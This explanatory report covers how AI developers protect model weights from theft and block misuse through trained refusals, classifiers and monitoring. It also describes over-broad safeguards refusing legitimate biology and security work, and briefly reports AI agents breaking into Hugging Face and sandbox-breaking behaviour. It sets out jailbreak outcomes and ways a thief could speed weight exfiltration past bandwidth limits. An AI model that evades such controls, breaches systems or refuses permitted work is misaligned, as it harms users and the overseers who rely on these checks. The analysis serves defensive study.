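On 9 November, Anthropic again released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards for hacking and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). In June, access to Mythos 5 had been limited to Glasswing partners, with biology researchers to follow. An application process gives smaller organisations a better chance, but Anthropic must now judge applicants it does not know. Careful vetting becomes more important as access widens, because each wrong approval gives the unrestricted abilities to someone who may misuse them.

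OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. By then it had also changed its process for approving models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In August, internal work with the first Astra had already begun when OpenAI recognised that the model might be Critical, and the company had to pause the parts of that work that were not secure enough. A review before staff use gives OpenAI a chance to consider earlier whether a model might be Critical.

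## How are model weights protected from theft?

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Someone building a weapon would need to ask many questions, so Anthropic worried more about long, unsupervised access to Claude Opus 4, which a stolen copy would provide, than about a single harmful answer.

Weights are also an attractive target because they are much cheaper to use than to make. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could generate a 100,000-word book for under a dollar. The thief would still need computers large enough to hold the model, which might stop a lone amateur. The greater danger is that a thief sells or publishes the weights.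 Models from Meta and Mistral had leaked by early 2024, and RAND counts at least one of them among the most capable of its time.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from phishing and password cracking to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have used the great majority of them against real organisations. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

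The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for five groups of attackers. Each security level is the protection needed against one of these groups and any weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading state agencies |
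| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Security level 1 (SL1) is roughly the security of an average technology company. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state is willing to put into one target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

SL5 was out of reach for AI companies in 2024, and RAND's analysis of state attackers suggests why. States have used new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and a company cannot test its defences against methods it doesn't know about. Most intrusions by advanced groups go unnoticed for years. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead, because a state that already owns the tools pays little to reuse them. States have broken into organisations with far more security experience than any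 AI company. A company that sells access to its model also has to keep the model online, which limits how far it can isolate the weights.

Work on SL5 has since begun. The 2026 standard, a first revision, defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, so meeting it would not guarantee protection against them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" here means hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, employees without access to the weights, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. The standard does not cover insiders who have access to the weights, states that target Anthropic in particular, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new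 attacks from unknown software flaws.

This protection is close to SL3 against outsiders. Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That is plausible for CBRN-3, since a state weapons programme hardly needs the kind of help a novice does. But a state could steal the weights and then lose them, and terrorists could end up with a copy that they could never have stolen from Anthropic themselves. RAND's examples of severe breaches include leaks from US intelligence agencies, including one that exposed the CIA's hacking tools.

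Anthropic planned its defences around six routes of attack:

- taking over an employee's laptop, phone or other device;
- tampering with outside software or services that the company depends on;
- breaking into an office or coercing an employee;
- attacking servers and other systems in the cloud;
- gaining more access from a limited starting point;
- getting the weights out of the company.

A successful theft usually takes several steps. A criminal might send an employee a malicious file, take over the laptop, use it to reach more sensitive systems and copy the weights to a computer outside the company. The company can stop the theft at any step, so it does not need every control to work every time.

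Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, which blocks much ordinary malware even if someone opens a malicious attachment. Changes to code that affects the weights or the security systems must have cryptographic signatures showing who made them. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes and names a team responsible for the most important parts of the code. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which saves time but also gives it a small role in protecting its own weights.

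An employee who needs access to the weights has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. A criminal who has taken over one employee's account would still have to deceive or compromise a second person. Two-person approval is weaker if the approver is busy and accepts any reasonable-sounding request.

These measures were among more than 100 new controls. Most follow established practice at other security-conscious companies, which is reassuring because others have already found many of the weaknesses. Anthropic also requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, and it sets traps that alert its security team when an intruder touches them.

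In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just within the standard's expected range of roughly 5–10%. A year earlier, the company had given a figure of around 8%. The drop does not show that security got worse, because a smaller share of a larger staff can still be more people, and the two figures may not count the same jobs. The percentage is also a poor measure of protection because it doesn't reflect what those employees achieved.

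ASL-3 also requires plans for audits, including independent checks of the threat analysis, tests of a sample of controls, and simulated attacks by outside experts. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. It also listed several exceptions and bypasses to its controls as work still to do, but did not say how many there were or how serious they were.

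### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic considered its limit on outgoing data the most unusual of the new controls. Weights are far larger than most data a thief might want to steal, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. The aim is to give the security team time to notice the transfer before it finishes.

If *S* is the size of the weights in bytes and *R* is the speed in bits per second, the transfer takes

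*t* = 8*S* / *R* seconds.

A thief copying one terabyte of model weights would need about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. These sizes and speeds are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the size of its models or its actual bandwidth limits. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models reached terabytes in size.

Whether 9.3 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company notices the theft. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. The incident shows that a serious breach can go unnoticed for days, although it did not involve stolen weights, and a company may watch its weights more closely than its test environments. In a week, a thief limited to ten megabits per second would get about 76% of the file, probably too little to run the model properly. At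 one gigabit per second, the thief would get the whole file in a little over two hours.

Faster detection would greatly reduce how much a thief could copy. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying behaviour by a model, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If a company detected theft that quickly, a thief would get only about 2 gigabytes at the slower speed and 225 gigabytes at the faster one.

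Thieves can make the transfer faster, however. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding it to four bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse but may still be good enough for the thief. A thief could also send parts of the file through several connections at once. If the company limits each connection separately, ten connections can carry ten times as much data as one.

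| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, one connection | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter, one connection | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Full weights, ten connections | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Compressed weights, ten connections | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Both methods let a transfer that should take more than nine days finish in an afternoon. The company can prevent the second method by limiting the total flow of data out of all its secure systems, but it has to know every path by which data can leave. Anthropic mapped these paths to set its own limits, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

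A patient thief can instead send so little each day that nothing looks unusual. At 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte takes 100 days, which is a short time for state groups that stay hidden for years. To prevent an intruder from taking a terabyte over a year, the company would have to keep its total outgoing traffic below about 0.25 megabits per second, which would be very hard for a business that sends answers to customers all day. It would be better to send answers through a narrow, text-only channel and block almost everything else, although a thief might then try to disguise weights as answers.

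Limits on how fast data can leave a system do not stop someone from carrying out a disk or stealing another copy of the weights from a less protected system. They also do not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected them to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company. Claude Opus 4 therefore probably had only part of this protection at launch. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, though RAND's list includes ways to reach even those.

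### The change to insider protection

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covered. The previous version had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. It still covered other employees.

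Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The danger behind CBRN-3 is that many people might get an unprotected model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was a likelier cause than theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security concerned models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. There Anthropic mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

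The day after the launch, critics objected that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that "processes" weights or how many employees had access to one. If the phrase covered everyone who worked directly with the models, it could include a large share of the technical staff. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights, the chance that at least one would try is about 5% a year with 50 such people and about 39% with 500.

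The critics also doubted that a company could stop organised criminals without being able to stop its own insiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. They are partly right, because once a hacker controls the account, the company needs much the same defences against the hacker as against an insider. But security keys and approved-software lists make an account harder to take over, while doing nothing about an employee who already has legitimate access. A hacker who uses a stolen account is also still an outsider, so Anthropic still had to defend against that attack.

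Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable for the months after a release. A jailbreak posted online can reach many people at once, and they don't need their own computers to run the model. But the company can fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, while published weights stay available permanently. The comparison also leaves out competitors and criminals who might steal a valuable model for money, after which it could spread to people who want weapons.

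The critics were more worried about models that can automate research. A less careful developer that stole such a model could use it to build better ones quickly, so theft matters too, though sabotage may be the more obvious danger. One critic accepted that the weaker standard might be defensible for biology alone.

The timing also raised suspicion, because it is unclear why Anthropic needed to change the old standard a week before launch if its security already met it. Anthropic might have been relying on temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or might have noticed that the old wording didn't match its view of the danger. No public evidence shows whether it would have met the old standard on 22 May. After the exclusion, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls were strong enough to stop insiders, though two-person approval applies to them.

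A related dispute concerns the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as secure as the computers that hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this should include teams at these companies, which have physical access to the machines. It concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

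Anthropic's side replied that people at the cloud providers also count as insiders, and that the 14 May change had therefore already excluded this case. The critics thought this reading was strained, because the policy elsewhere describes insiders as employees and has separate rules for partners. Both sides thought a large cloud company was unlikely to attempt such a theft. The dispute still matters because two informed readers of the policy disagreed about whether it covered some of the companies with the easiest access to the weights.

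### Astra and stronger security

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for Astra's weights when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Astra's hacking abilities would make a stolen copy useful to attackers far more capable than novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and tightened access to them.

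Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone who lacks the key. It is particularly valuable for checkpoints, because a developer may save many during training and each is a complete copy of the model. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls that computer or steals the key can get around the encryption. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require reading all its weights. A developer can therefore give staff an interface that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult.

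OpenAI also changed its networks so that breaking into one system should not be enough to reach the internet or the rest of the company. It cut back permanent access rights, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began investing in continuous tests of its defences, in which its own models simulate attacks. It made these changes mainly to contain its models after the Hugging Face incident, but they should also help protect the weights, because a thief who gets into an isolated system faces the same barriers as a model trying to get out of one. OpenAI wrote that the work had come at great cost and had delayed its research.

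OpenAI listed checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among its main safety measures when it released Astra in September. It neither said publicly which attackers these measures were meant to stop nor rated the measures on RAND's scale. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed description would help attackers, but naming the kinds of attacker, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, would reveal much less.

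Models like Astra also make it harder to keep any security level. Anthropic's standard assumed that only about ten groups outside governments could build attacks on previously unknown flaws. In tests by Irregular, Astra found and exploited such flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including a severe one that let anyone read and change data without logging in. AI companies rely on similar software to protect their weights. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target in those tests, so good security still helped. But if criminals get models with comparable abilities, a company could fall from SL3 to SL2 without any change in its defences.

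Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two higher thresholds. One is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the other is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. At the AI research threshold, the recommendation also covers theft or misuse by malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic excluded such insiders from ASL-3.

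These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans ambitious projects to find security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive records of its internal AI development that it can search for signs of insider threats. The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own plans is largest for new weapons, because ASL-3 does not cover the targeted attacks by states that SL4 is meant to stop.

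The SL4 recommendation is also conditional, because Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety agreement. If all the leading developers and their governments joined such an agreement, they would no longer have to defend their weights against each other. This could save a lot of money, but it would require considerable trust, because a company that prepared only for the remaining attackers would be exposed if a government broke the agreement.

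### Whether outsiders can check a developer's level

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what developers publish. Google DeepMind stated in 2025 that its protections matched SL2, but such statements are unusual. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. The speaker added that no one had stated this publicly. If the estimate is right, most leading developers were at least a level below what Anthropic recommends for its higher thresholds.

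Outsiders could not conclude much from a lack of reported thefts. Security officials told RAND that the public never learned about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to use it quietly, and the company might not know about the theft. A lack of reports is better evidence that criminals have not stolen a model to sell or publish, because their customers would have to find out about it.

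Anthropic holds several security certificates that many ordinary businesses also have, including ISO 27001 for information security and SOC 2 Type 2. Auditors had to examine the company before it received them, so the certificates provide some independent evidence that it has a working security programme. They are not designed to test whether a cybercrime syndicate could steal a terabyte of weights.

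Anthropic has also committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows its policy, but that review covers procedures and not whether the protections work. Anthropic's risk reports have to describe its security measures and how effective they are, and outside reviewers can see versions with very little removed. A review of these reports could show the public whether an independent expert agrees with Anthropic about its security. Anthropic only has to commission a full review of a report if a model has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

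RAND later studied how other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, get companies to follow security standards. It found that this requires capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. AI developers have put requirements in writing, but compliance with ASL-3 was checked largely internally. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that Anthropic itself judges whether it complies with its policy.

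A public audit could be useful without revealing how the defences work. Independent testers could spend several months trying to reach the weights with the money and skills of a criminal syndicate, then publish which security level they tested, whether they succeeded and how long the company took to notice. The results would be weak evidence about SL4 or SL5, because private testers cannot imitate a state's secret methods. For SL3, where attackers use mostly familiar techniques, outsiders would learn much more from such a test than from a count of controls or security staff.

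## How is misuse of a released model blocked, and what does the blocking cost?

Attackers who cannot steal the weights have to use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect requests and answers. To get dangerous help, they first have to get past the model's training to refuse and then past the classifier guards. If both safeguards fail, the developer can still find the exchange in stored traffic, restrict the account and fix the weakness that let the request through.

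### Why universal jailbreaks are the main target

Anthropic's main concern in designing its ASL-3 deployment measures, as with stolen weights, was the long series of questions that someone building a weapon would have to ask. It did not design the measures to stop every harmful answer. They often block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, but Anthropic wrote that this was not their purpose.

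A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, so whoever has one is in effect using an unprotected model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this matters most for people without expertise, who need reliable answers because they cannot check them, help with the great majority of their questions, and specific instructions instead of general knowledge. A jailbreak that works on one question in three gives them little of what they need.

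Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets them all 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). With twenty steps, the figure is about 0.004%. The calculation exaggerates the protection because real attackers can ask again or find the missing answers elsewhere, but it still shows that imperfect blocking can help a lot when the task is long.

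OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so needing a new jailbreak for each one would soon make the attack impractical. The argument is somewhat weaker for hacking than for biology, because a single answer containing a working exploit can be used against many targets.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions with four options each. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A beginner who cannot spot the wrong answers gains little from such a jailbreak. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

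### Trained refusal

The first barrier is the model's training, in which developers show it harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This training adds little to the cost of running the model, but determined attackers often get past it.

OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depend heavily on who is asking. All the figures are for the models alone, without classifier guards.

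| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely, general test | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests answered | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looked fairly safe in biology on the general test, but it refused only about one in ten of the prompts written to break it. OpenAI notes that the comparison puts older models at a disadvantage, because attacking models wrote the jailbreaks to defeat them. Astra's advantage therefore partly reflects how OpenAI built the test. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. Astra also beat earlier models in a test where the attacker could adapt to its answers.

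The table also shows a small cost. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Classifier guards don't depend on the model's willingness to refuse. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, takes its name from a "constitution", here a list of written rules about what the guard should block and allow. Researchers build and use the guard in four steps:

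1. They write categories of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then use models to translate and reword the examples and to add jailbreak attempts.
3. The researchers train language models on these examples to tell harmful content from harmless content.
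4. When the service is running, one classifier checks each request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If the second classifier's score passes a set limit, the answer stops there.

The permitted categories matter because a guard trained only on forbidden content would block too much. Written rules also make the system easy to extend, since researchers can add a new danger to the list and generate new examples.

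The classifier that checks answers has a difficult job because it must judge an answer before it is complete. Let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate of that after *t* tokens (words or parts of words). Training reduces the sum

Σₜ error(*y*, *p*ₜ),

together with a term that preserves the classifier's general grasp of language. The classifier therefore learns to recognise early where an answer is heading. In use, the highest estimate so far is what counts, because one high score ends the answer. Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training from the current estimate to this running maximum.

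Anthropic tested two versions of the safeguard. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful attacker used several jailbreaks to get fully detailed answers to six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it.

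The second version used smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and rules about chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results come from different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that was too strict to use, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The 0.38% figure also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

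The study also shows that classifiers depend on the software around them. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the attacker had benefited from an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Anthropic later had a larger problem of the same kind when it failed to run its classifiers on its contractor platforms.

### Cheaper guards

A company has a strong reason not to use a guard that adds almost a quarter to the cost of every answer. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reduced this cost in three stages.

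An "exchange classifier" first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers. It reads each answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless by itself. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. Adding a smaller classifier in front then reduced the share of traffic the exchange classifier had to read to about 10%. Finally, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier.

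A linear probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

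In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Ordinary traffic refused |
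|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest design would add less than 1%, well below the 5% that Anthropic's chief executive has given for some models. That would make *C*, the cost of protection in the earlier decision rule, much smaller.

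The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found only one serious weakness in the newest system, but they made only about 198,000 attempts. They would have found one or none about half the time if it were no better than the system with a small classifier in front, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the earlier design. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in roughly 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version before it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

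OpenAI added activation-based classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model in July 2026. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. All conversations also go through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a reasoning model then compares them with OpenAI's categories of danger.

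On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous hacking cases. Hacking is probably harder to catch because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests.

### When almost every request is innocent

Even if a guard is very accurate, most of the conversations it stops will be innocent, because so few users are trying to build weapons. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and 10 are harmful. A guard that stops 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of innocent ones would stop 9 or 10 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

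More generally, let *h* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the guard catches, and *f* the share of innocent ones that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

The table keeps the 10 harmful conversations and the 95% catch rate.

| Innocent conversations flagged | Number flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
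| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

The first and third rows use the refusal rates that Anthropic's researchers reported for their practical 2025 classifiers and for the version with a probe. The number of harmful conversations is invented, and nobody outside the developers has a good basis for estimating the real number.

A guard can be worth using even if it raises many false alarms. If each false alarm wasted $5 worth of a user's time, a guard with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would cost users about $5,000 for each harmful conversation it stopped. That is cheap if even a small share of those conversations could contribute to a pandemic.

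But some users get more false alarms than others. If one conversation in a thousand is about virology, a guard could block all of them and still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. An average rate is therefore a poor measure of the burden on users unless the developer also publishes rates for the professions most affected.

### Finding misuse afterwards

A single flag is weak evidence against a user, so developers need other information before they act. Anthropic reviews stored traffic with systems that can use more time and computing power than the live classifiers. These systems are more accurate, but they cannot block an answer that a user has already read. Anthropic uses them mainly to find successful jailbreaks, measure how often the live classifiers fail, and count false alarms.

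Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If a guard stops 95% of harmful requests, each independently of the others, an attacker without a universal jailbreak would need an average of 20 tries for each answer. Getting ten answers would take about 200 tries, and the guard would block about 190 of them. The developer could easily find that pattern unless the attacker spread the attempts over many accounts. A virologist doing legitimate work may also collect dozens of flags in a month, so the developer has to look at what the person asked for as well as the number of flags.

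OpenAI sends accounts that exceed certain risk levels to a more thorough automated review, and some to a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, limit the model's biology or hacking abilities, or ban the user. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which makes sense if their work looks legitimate. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

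These checks have found real cases. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The disclosure does not show how many other cases went unnoticed. The users were trained researchers, whereas CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High threshold are mainly about novices.

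### Repairing weaknesses

Developers want to hear about jailbreaks before attackers share them. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and gives participants test questions related to the threats it worries about. Without the payments, some people who find a jailbreak might sell it. Anthropic also hires companies that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

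Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on how serious the problem is. One method is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier to block them. Anthropic found that this works well against similar attacks but less well against different ones.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US export controls that took the model off the market in June 2026. When the model returned, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a good result against a known technique, but it is only weak evidence that the classifier would block new ones.

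OpenAI found a particularly worrying jailbreak in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's fixes.

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, though it had details of the safeguards that ordinary attackers would not have. OpenAI worked to repair each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. For Astra, four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and took measures against them.

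Anthropic considers it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. Fixing jailbreaks quickly is therefore as important as having strong safeguards at release. A jailbreak is a more serious problem the less time it takes to find and the longer it takes to fix.

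Since Astra's release, OpenAI has also monitored the model's own actions when it uses tools, in case it goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

### What users lose

Fable 5, which switches restricted topics to Claude Opus 4.8, provides the best record of how often broad blocking affects users. At Anthropic's upper limit of 5% of sessions, there would be 500,000 switches in 10 million sessions, far more than in any row of the table above. Anthropic chose to restrict whole subjects, not only requests that looked dangerous, so these switches are not all false alarms in the same sense.

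Switching a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when a classifier intervenes protects the public only if Opus 4.8, with its own safeguards, can safely handle requests that Fable 5 can't. At launch, developers who had built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal instead of the switch.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the arrangement by arguing that users would otherwise have had the weaker Opus 4.8 in every session instead of 5% of them. This is persuasive if Anthropic would have withheld Fable 5 until it had more precise classifiers, but it is little comfort to biologists, who got Opus 4.8 in far more than 5% of their sessions.

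Security researchers complained soon after the launch that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, according to the French news article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Biologists had even more to complain about. Even thezvi, who supported the safeguards, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic wrote that it had known the blocks would frustrate legitimate users.

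Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring subjects such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that most of the original blocks had fallen on requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, many of the early blocks came from imprecise classifiers and were not needed for safety.

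The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. The safeguards also affected harmless users, so OpenAI let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to hacking.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent, measured the trade-off in biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Because harmless requests are far more common in real traffic, the additional harmless requests refused would greatly outnumber the additional dangerous ones stopped, though the reverse would be true in a test with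 equal numbers of each.

Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic stores traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises to log every time an employee looks at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. A hospital or law firm that cannot let an outside company keep its data may therefore be unable to use these models, even if it never asks about weapons.

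Being open about safeguards can also lead to more false alarms. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard, hidden from users, that made it less useful for developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, it changed the safeguard within 48 hours so that the model visibly switched to Opus 4.8. But attackers can test a visible safeguard until they learn its limits, so Anthropic had to make it broader to keep it effective, and it warned users to expect more false alarms. The change still seems worthwhile, because users cannot rely on any of a model's answers if they don't know whether the company has weakened them.

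### Exemptions for vetted users

Before exempting an organisation from any of Claude Opus 4's filters, Anthropic checked that it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic kept monitoring the organisation's use and could turn the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse.

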